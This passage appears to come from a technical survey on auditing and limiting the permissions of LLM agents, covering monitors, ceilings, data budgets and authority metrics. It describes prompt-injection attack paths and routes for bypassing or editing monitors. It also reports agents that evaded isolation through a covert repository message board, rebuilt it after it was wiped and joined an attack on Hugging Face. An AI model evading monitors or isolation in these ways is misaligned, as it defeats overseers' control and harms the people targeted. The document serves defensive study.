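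Some systems also give an agent more permissions as it meets certain conditions. Suppose a coding agent is allowed to deploy its work once the tests pass. If the agent can edit the tests, it can make them pass, so the auditor must treat deployment as reachable from the start. If Priya also has to sign off, and the agent cannot control her account or obtain her signature, deployment stays out of reach until she signs.

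Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, call the set of permissions an agent could obtain in this way its "escalation closure". It is the fixed point of the same kind of forward chaining used in the worked audit. The closure errs on the side of including too much, because the steps that lead to one permission might rule out those that lead to another.

### Enforcing a ceiling

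The third response is to stop the graph from growing past a limit. Zhang and Zhang propose fixing a ceiling when the user grants authority. If the agent later asks for different permissions, it gets only those within the ceiling:

active permissions = requested permissions ∩ ceiling

The auditor can then compute a static bound from the ceiling without tracking what the agent does below it. Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent's effects stay within the ceiling if four conditions hold. First, a monitor (a program outside the model that checks actions before they happen) must cover every protected action. Second, the monitor's description of an action must include all the action's effects. Third, subagents must receive no more authority than their parents have. Fourth, the agent must not be able to alter the monitor. Zhang and Zhang didn't test the idea on working agents, but three other systems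 have working monitors.

### A graph built call by call

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, describe SEAgent, a mandatory access control framework. Mandatory access control means that a central set of rules decides what programs may do, and the programs can't change those rules. SEAgent applies its rules to a graph of users, agents, tools and databases, which it builds during the run:

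1. A user's request adds the user, the first agent and an edge between them.
2. A tool call adds a node for that call and an edge from the agent to it. When the tool returns a result, SEAgent adds an edge back to the agent.
3. Retrieving text from a database adds an edge from the database to the agent.
4. A message between agents adds an edge from the sender to the recipient.

Suppose an agent reads a text message containing an instruction to have the settings agent uninstall Slack, and passes the instruction on. If the settings agent obeys, its tool call would complete this path:

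message reader → message agent → settings agent → uninstall tool

SEAgent checks the path against its rules before the tool runs. One rule blocks any path from unfiltered outside content to a tool that changes or executes something moderately or highly sensitive. The rule doesn't depend on the message's wording, so a more persuasive message wouldn't get past it.

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent against two sets of prompt-injection attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, and extended the second to include poisoned databases. They measured its effect on ordinary work with API-Bank, which has 214 tasks and 52 tools. The comparison includes IsolateGPT, an earlier defense that keeps tools apart:

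| Measure | No defense | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
| Worst result in any InjecAgent category | 80.00% | 54.55% | 0% |
| Correct calls, tasks with one tool | 70.33% | 53.95% | 74.73% |
| Correct calls, tasks with two tools | 79.27% | 37.32% | 71.34% |
| Correct calls, tasks with three or more tools | 63.43% | 37.25% | 67.91% |

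SEAgent wrongly blocked only two API-Bank tasks, both because it treated Wikipedia as unfiltered. In that test, each conversation was packed into one request and SEAgent's memory component was off. With the original conversations and the memory component on, SEAgent scored 50.00% on two-tool tasks, compared with 74.39% for the undefended agent.

In multi-agent tests, agents using SEAgent met 74.24% of the goals in travel tasks, up from 71.97% without it, and 63.11% in mortgage tasks, up from 52.46%. But Ji and colleagues left out the labels and rules in those tests, so the results don't measure how much legitimate work the rules would block.

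The 0% attack rates depend on correct labels. A language model proposed labels for each tool, such as its sensitivity and whether its results are trustworthy, and people corrected them. Ji and colleagues also assume that the tools come from a trusted supplier, and they wrote the rules with these kinds of attack in mind. SEAgent allows any action that matches no rule. When a rule requires asking the user, the user can choose "Always allow this pattern", which adds a permanent exception, so the approval problem also applies to SEAgent.

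### Budgets that only shrink

SEAgent's rules mostly concern which tools and agents lie on a path. ChainCaps, which Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, describe, follows the data. It gives each value a budget, which is the set of things an agent may still do with that value. A salary spreadsheet might have a budget that allows only showing it to the user, while public news may be shown or sent outside the company. When a tool combines values, the result keeps only what all of them allow:

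result's budget = tool's own limit ∩ first input's budget ∩ second input's budget ∩ …

The agent can therefore show a summary of the salaries and the news but not send it. Jiang and colleagues prove that, unless someone grants an explicit exception, a chain of tool calls can't give data a permitted use that any of its sources lacked. The proof covers only data movements that pass through ChainCaps, which sits between the agent and its tool servers.

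ChainCaps can't determine which parts of a model's context influenced its next action, so it applies the budgets of everything the model has read. This can block harmless work. It blocked 45% of a set of difficult but legitimate tasks, and clearing the accumulated limits between tasks reduced this to 20%.

In the main test of ChainCaps, five models each attempted 56 attack tasks and 26 legitimate ones three times. Depending on the model, attacks succeeded 25.2–67.8% of the time without ChainCaps and 0–4.8% with it. The models completed 100% of the legitimate tasks without ChainCaps and 96–100% with it. The tasks focus on unsafe combinations of tools, so the attack rates don't apply to ordinary office work.

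These results also depend on the manifests, files in which someone lists each source's budget and what each tool can do:

| Who or what guided the manifests | Attacks blocked | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100% | 100% |
| A checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| No guidance | 27.3% | 50% |

Text can lose its restrictions when an agent copies it into a shared file. In the invented company, the budget for posts on the public tracker could exclude editing the build script. But the triage agent copies problems from those posts into the wiki, and the coding agent reads the wiki in a separate session. There, the text would get the wiki's initial budget, which might allow those edits. The auditor can find this problem before any agent runs by following the path from the tracker to the script and comparing the budgets along it.

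### Quotas and single-use approvals

Some limits concern how often an agent does something. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a language of the same name for writing such limits, together with a monitor that checks each call. The core of the monitor is written in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs about programs.

In Agenra's main example, an agent must send the public part of a report to Alice once. The policy requires the text to come from a tool that removes private fields and the address to come from the company directory. An optional approval covers one exact message and expires when the agent uses it. Agenra counts the attempt against the one-message limit before the mail tool runs, so the agent can't send a second message by reporting that the first one failed.

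Limits like these break forward chaining's assumption that gaining one item never makes an intruder lose another. Suppose an agent has two single-use permissions, the first to delete file B and the second to delete file A, and Agenra uses the first permission that fits. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B for a legitimate task. The remaining permission allows an unwanted second deletion of A, for example if someone recreates the file.

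Agenra can check before a run whether a change to a policy preserves every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 changes to test the check. It approved all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. Approval doesn't establish that a change is safe, since allowing two messages instead of one preserves every old sequence but also permits new ones.

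Agenra looks for unsafe sequences by exploring every combination of calls, results and approvals in a supplied model, up to a chosen length. For the report task, searching up to six events took 0.8 seconds and covered 66,575 states. Searching up to eight took 154 seconds and covered 12.3 million states, about 185 times as many. Neither search found a violation with a limit of one message, but with a limit of two, the search found the second message. The rapid growth in states restricts this method to short workflows, and finding no violation in them does not rule out violations in longer ones.

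Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues tested two open models, Qwen and Hermes, with Agenra, with a simple guard they had written by hand, and with no guard. Under attack, Qwen sent the private report in 15 of 20 unguarded runs and Hermes in one of 20. With either guard, neither model sent it. The attacks still disrupted the work. With or without a guard, Qwen completed only five of 20 deliveries and Hermes ten. Without an attack, both models completed all five deliveries in each setup.

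Agenra was therefore no better than the simple guard at stopping these attacks. The trials used an early policy that didn't require the message to come from the filtering tool. When the researchers replayed the recorded calls, that policy would have allowed five that the simple guard blocked. After they added the missing rule, Agenra blocked all five. Agenra enforces only the rules someone has written, and it relies on tools doing only what their descriptions list and on calls happening one at a time.

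Monitors had fewer successful attacks to prevent when agents ran on newer models. In further Agenra trials with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, none of the 18 attacks in each setup succeeded, even without a guard. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) tested a monitor that fixes the list of permitted tools based on the user's request, before the agent reads anything else. On recorded runs of an older model, GPT-4o, the full version of this monitor reduced the attack success rate from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it flagged 40% of legitimate tasks. On GPT-5.2 with no defense, the same attack failed in all 20 runs.

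The monitor may still be necessary despite those 20 failures, because an attack that works only occasionally could easily fail that many times, and Shavit didn't test attackers who adapt to the defense. But attack rates measured on older models probably overstate how many attacks a monitor would stop today.

### Where each method needs the other

A static graph covers actions that no agent has yet taken, so an auditor can remove a dangerous permission before anyone uses it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a limitation of such guarantees in systems that verify an agent's workflow in advance. The guarantees cover every run of that workflow, but someone has to specify it beforehand, and many agents plan as they go.

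Without a monitor, the auditor has to assume that an agent may do anything its permissions allow. If Helper can read the payroll and send email, the graph must include a path from the payroll to the outside world. Removing either permission would close the path, but it would also stop legitimate work. ChainCaps could leave both permissions in place and block only messages that might contain payroll data. A static graph also has no edge for a token that an agent happens to find in a file, but a monitor could stop the agent from using it.

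A monitor by itself can miss what happens after an approved action. In some of the attacks that still succeeded against ChainCaps, the agent wrote a script for later execution. In the invented company, the monitor might allow the coding agent to edit the build script because that is the agent's job, but the build runner executes the script later, outside the monitor's control. A static graph shows in advance that the script leads to production.

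Static analysis can also check the monitor. *guardscope* (2026) examines a monitor's source code and predicts which of 15 routes for an agent's actions the monitor can check. An agent might be able to bypass the monitor, for example by using a saved token to contact a service directly. It might also be able to edit the file that holds the monitor's rules or saved approvals, which is a write-then-execute edge from the agent to the monitor. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) emphasizes that monitors relying on past events need an accurate record of where data came from. The auditor should therefore find out who can change that record.

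If no such route exists, the auditor can add the monitor's limits to the graph as conditions on composite edges and search again. The monitor wouldn't stop the remaining paths even when it works correctly, so closing them requires changing the permissions or the monitor's rules.

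## Measuring the authority that agents hold

A company that adds a reviewer or monitor will want to know how much less its agents can do afterwards, and the answer depends heavily on what the company counts.

### Why counting tools misleads

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a broad access token. The assistant has about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and they work in every repository its user can access. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. Removing the rest would cut the number of tools by about 95%, but the remaining two would still work in all of those repositories, including the private ones.

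The number of tools an agent has can also be a misleading measure of its authority, because different tools may lead to the same result. If an agent has two tools that can each change the payroll, removing one leaves its authority over the payroll unchanged. A single general-purpose tool that runs commands may also be able to do more than dozens of specialized ones. Counting permissions has the same problems, since permissions can overlap and a single one may lead to many results.

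### Counting outcomes instead

In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (September 2026) proposed counting outcomes. They start with a fixed list, which includes outcomes such as reading a file of credentials. For each outcome, they look for every group of principals that can achieve it together but couldn't if any member were removed.

Take the coding agent from the invented company, with Priya approving changes to the build script, and suppose the list has three outcomes:

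| Outcome | Smallest group that can achieve it |
|---|---|
| Read the source code | The agent alone |
| Change the build script | The agent and Priya |
| Delete the backups | Nobody |

Chen and colleagues calculate three measures from such a list.

**System Authority** is the share of outcomes that anyone can achieve:

achievable outcomes ÷ all outcomes = 2/3

**Authority Separation** is the average size of the smallest group, over the achievable outcomes only:

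(1 + 2)/2 = 1.5

**Principal Authority** measures how much one participant can do. For participant *p* and outcome *x*, let d(p, x) be the size of the smallest group that achieves *x* and needs *p*. With *n* outcomes on the list,

Principal Authority of *p* = (1/n) × Σ 1/d(p, x)

where Σ means adding up over all the outcomes, and an outcome that *p* can't help achieve adds zero. The agent scores (1 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 0.5, and Priya scores (0 + 1/2 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.17.

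Like Miller and Shapiro's arrangement-only bound, these measures assume that everyone in a group cooperates. A change that Priya would refuse still counts as achievable, because she could approve it.

### Thirteen configurations of three coding agents

Chen and colleagues applied the measures to OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. Their list, Agent-599, has 599 outcomes in 46 categories, including changes to files, user accounts, databases and deployed software. They studied the source code of specific versions of each product and ran controlled tests, supplying the reviewers' approvals themselves.

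The table shows how many outcomes needed one, two or three participants. "Model Review" is a Gemini setting that adds a language model as a reviewer.

| Configuration | One | Two | Three | Not achievable | Authority Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 1.467 |
| Codex Auto | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 1.467 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 1.000 |
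| OpenCode Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 1.000 |
| Gemini Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 1.857 |
| Gemini Default + Model Review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 2.837 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 1.692 |
| Gemini Auto-edit + Model Review | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 2.672 |
| Gemini Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 1.013 |
| Gemini Yolo + Model Review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 1.993 |
| Gemini Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 1.092 |
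| Gemini Plan + Model Review | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 1.947 |

In Codex's Ask mode, the assistant can achieve 318 outcomes alone and another 279 if the user approves. Its Principal Authority is therefore

(318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764

Full Access raises the number of achievable outcomes only from 597 to 599, but the assistant can then achieve all of them alone, and its score rises to 1. System Authority barely changes because Ask mode's 597 outcomes already include everything the user might approve. A user who reads requests carefully would notice a much bigger difference between the two modes.

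OpenCode's Plan mode restricts the main agent's ordinary file editing. Yet Plan and Build can achieve the same 537 outcomes, each with a single participant, because the restriction leaves other ways to make the same changes. Gemini's Plan mode removes the tool for running commands, which reduces the achievable outcomes from 552 to 76.

Gemini's Plan mode also shows why Authority Separation can be misleading by itself. Plan mode removes most of the outcomes that needed approval, and the metric averages only the outcomes that remain. Its value is therefore 1.092, compared with 1.857 in Default mode, which could be mistaken for weaker checks.

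A check on individual requests is weaker than a limit on what a running program can reach. Chen and colleagues found gaps in the request checks of Codex and OpenCode, and reported them privately to the developers. In Codex, a sandbox still protected files outside the agent's workspace, so deleting them required a reviewer's approval. OpenCode had no sandbox around commands, so the agent could delete those files without the user's approval.

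Like attack-path graphs, the results may omit routes that researchers missed. A newly discovered route could make another outcome achievable or reduce the number of participants an outcome requires. System Authority is therefore a lower limit, and the number of participants listed for each outcome is an upper limit, so a missed route can make a product look safer than it is.

The list also gives every outcome the same weight, so reading a harmless file counts as much as deploying software. Chen and colleagues allow other weights, but someone would have to choose them.

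### Adding agents that copy authority or divide it

An extra agent can affect these measures in two ways, which Chen and colleagues call replication and separation. Replication means the new agent can independently achieve the same outcomes as the existing one, while separation means the existing agent now needs the new one's agreement.

Codex's assistant can start other agents like itself. In Ask mode, the original and each new agent score 0.764. If the assistant starts nine, each of the ten agents can achieve the same 318 outcomes alone. System Authority and Authority Separation stay the same, but an attacker now has ten agents to target. If each reads different outside content, the attacker needs to steer only one of them to achieve those outcomes. On an attack-path graph, starting more agents would increase the exposure of everything they can reach.

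An agent's role is a poor guide to how much it replicates. OpenCode's Explore agent, whose job is to look through code, scores 0.896, the same as the main agent. In Gemini, the Investigator is more limited, scoring 0.115 without Model Review, and the CLI Help agent scores zero.

Dividing authority between two agents lowers the original agent's score. In Gemini's Yolo mode, which rarely asks the user for approval, the assistant scores 0.916. With Model Review on, the assistant's score falls to 0.468 and the reviewer scores 0.450, because most outcomes now require both of them.

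A reviewer can also have authority of its own. In Codex's Auto mode, a model called Guardian reviews the 279 outcomes that the user would approve in Ask mode. It can also achieve 134 outcomes alone, 104 of which are reads, so its score is (279/2 + 134)/599 = 0.457. An auditor who adds such a reviewer to a graph should include the reviewer's own tools as well as its approvals.

### A limit that shrinks with each delegation

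AuthorityLens compares whole configurations. *Bounded Agents* instead limits each agent in a chain of delegation. It uses "blast radius" more narrowly than attack-path tools do, to mean the resources that an agent has permission to use directly and can afford within a budget:

blast radius = permitted resources ∩ {resources with score ≤ ceiling − budget already used}

Each resource's score, from 0 to 1, combines how many people and systems it affects, how hard damage would be to reverse and how sensitive its data is:

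score = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

In the paper's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40, a customer record 0.72 and a production database 0.88.

Suppose an agent has permission to use all four, with a ceiling of 1 and 0.1 of its budget already used. It has 0.9 left, so all four are within its blast radius. If it starts a subagent, the subagent's ceiling is by default 70% of its parent's, or 0.7, and it inherits the 0.1 already used. That leaves 0.6, so the subagent's blast radius can include the document and the calendar entry but not the other two.

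The proof that a subagent's radius always lies within its parent's has three steps:

1. The subagent's permitted resources are those that both its parent's permissions and its own role allow, so they all lie within the parent's.
2. The subagent's ceiling is no higher than its parent's, and its used budget is no lower. It therefore has no more budget left, and can't afford any resource that its parent can't.
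3. A resource in the subagent's radius is both permitted and affordable for the subagent. By steps 1 and 2, it is also permitted and affordable for the parent, so it is in the parent's radius.

The same argument applies at every later delegation, but it would fail if subagents started with a fresh budget. A parent with a ceiling of 0.8 that had used 0.5 would have only 0.3 left, too little to access the team document, but a new subagent with a ceiling of 0.7 could still access it. Any budget the parent uses later must also count against the subagent, or the subagent could end up with more budget left than the parent.

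### When a more privileged agent reads the result

The theorem covers what an agent can use directly. Intake, one of the two agents that Parisel's threshold failed to connect, can write only to a ticket queue. The other agent, Payer, reads that queue and can change the payroll. Suppose a coordinator with access to the queue and a supplier mailbox started Intake. Payer works for the finance department, outside this chain of delegation.

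Intake's blast radius is the queue, which lies within its coordinator's radius of queue and mailbox. The theorem holds, but an attacker who controls Intake has this path:

Intake → ticket queue → Payer → payroll

The payroll is in neither Intake's radius nor the coordinator's. Payer changes it with its own permissions and budget, so limits on Intake have no effect at that point.

The theorem's ordering still holds for reachable authority. The coordinator can also write to the queue, so it can reach the payroll by the same route, and Intake's reachable authority stays within the coordinator's unless Intake has a channel that the coordinator lacks. But *Bounded Agents* also draws the practical conclusion that a compromised subagent's scope and budget limit the damage, and this fails because they limit only what the subagent does itself.

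*Bounded Agents* argues that the theorem also holds if an attacker controls several agents. This is true of each agent's radius, but the theorem doesn't bound what the attacker can do by influencing agents elsewhere. The paper's system can also forbid dangerous combinations of actions within a session. Such a rule might stop Payer if Payer and Intake shared a session and someone had listed the combination, but the system doesn't track combinations across sessions.

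*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that narrows permissions at each delegation in much the same way and also records which agents read which data. In one experiment, a planner gave a smart-home assistant a schedule with a corrupted entry. The assistant had typically sent seven faulty commands to a lamp when an alert arrived, 15 seconds after it began work. Without intervention, it sent 13 more. Blocking the schedule at its source stopped none of those 13, because the assistant had already read it. The system traced the data and blocked all 13, while an unrelated automation agent kept working.

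Zhan and colleagues also cite an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. During internal cybersecurity evaluations, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages through a shared software repository, using credentials they legitimately held. After OpenAI stopped the experiments and wiped the repository, newly started agents built another message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 then joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Narrowing the agents' other permissions wouldn't have closed this channel.

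### What the measures count

Authority can also vary over time. Parkinson and colleagues propose charging an agent for each minute that it holds extra access. In their example, read access has a weight of one, write access three and administrative access nine. The charge rises as the agent gets closer to combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to affect the outside world.

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with an agent repairing a failed software build. If the agent requested 20 minutes of read and write access at the start, the charge would be 240 units. If it first read the code, requested write access only when it was ready and gave up both after 12 minutes, the charge would be 93. These figures come from a simulation with invented settings, and they haven't tested whether real agents would respond to the charges. The program that issues credentials also can't charge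 for authority it doesn't track, such as a token that a tool has kept.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari et al., 2026) measures activity instead. Its monitor counts an agent's tool calls, its calls that write or execute something, and the amount of text its model processes. The monitor intervenes when a count exceeds a threshold, normally the 95th percentile for similar past tasks. This can help detect an attack, but it doesn't measure how much authority the agent holds, because an agent with access to everything would score low if it did little.

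| Measure | What it counts | Data it needs | Weights harm? | Weights likelihood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blast radius in an attack-path graph | Nodes reachable from a compromised node | Permissions, logins and other control relations | No | Only if someone adds success rates to the edges |
| Effective autonomy (Parisel) | Actions of an agent and of all the agents it can influence | Permissions, communication channels and the company's structure | Partly, because sensitivity affects which influence edges count | No |
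| AuthorityLens (Chen and colleagues) | Achievable outcomes and the participants each one needs | A list of outcomes and an analysis of every known route | No | No |
| Blast radius in *Bounded Agents* | Resources an agent may use directly and can afford | Permissions, resource scores and budget records | Yes | No |
| Authority held over time (Parkinson and colleagues) | Extra access, multiplied by the minutes an agent holds it | A log of access granted, with a weight for each kind | Partly, through the power of each permission and dangerous combinations | No |
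| Activity (Du and colleagues) | Tool calls, calls that write or execute, and text processed | Records of similar tasks | No | No, but it flags unusual activity |
| Spread of faulty data (Zhan and colleagues) | Tasks and pending actions that faulty data has reached | An alert and a record of what each agent read | No | No |

A low score on one measure is weak evidence of a low score on another. For example, Intake has a tiny blast radius in *Bounded Agents* but a large one in an attack-path graph that includes influence edges. A team needs the graph to find where an injected instruction could lead, while AuthorityLens is better for comparing the approval modes of one product.

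### A reviewer who reads the same text

Codex's Ask and Auto modes have identical System Authority and Authority Separation, although a person reviews requests in Ask mode and a model reviews them in Auto mode. The modes match because Chen and colleagues count any reviewer whose approval is required as a separate participant, regardless of how independent or careful that reviewer is.

People are far from perfect reviewers. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't show that 93% of attacks would succeed. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that on several plans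 a classifier would check each tool call in place of the usual user prompts.

A model doesn't get tired, but the text that misleads the agent may mislead the reviewer too. Suppose an injected instruction steers the agent 10% of the time, and the reviewer's approval is also necessary:

| How the reviewer responds when the agent has been steered | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| It approves 10% of the time, as it would if its errors were independent of the agent's | 1% |
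| It approves 80% of the time, because much of the same text misleads it | 8% |
| It always approves | 10% |

Authority Separation is the same in all three rows. In the last one, the reviewer adds no protection against this attack.

Some evidence suggests that models have trouble recognizing such text. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that classifiers did little better than guessing, and sometimes worse, when an attack misrepresented the situation instead of using familiar phrases such as "ignore all instructions". Those classifiers looked for injected text, so a reviewer that examines proposed actions might do better. Such a reviewer will be harder to manipulate if it sees only the user's request and the exact action, without the web pages and emails that the agent has read, although the action may still contain text that the attacker wrote.

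An auditor can allow for this by counting starting points as well as participants. The number of starting points for an outcome is the smallest number of accounts, people or outside sources that an attacker must control before forward chaining reaches it. In the invented company, changing the build script takes two participants whether Priya or the model reviews the request. It takes two starting points if Priya reviews it, assuming she is reliable, but only one if the model does.
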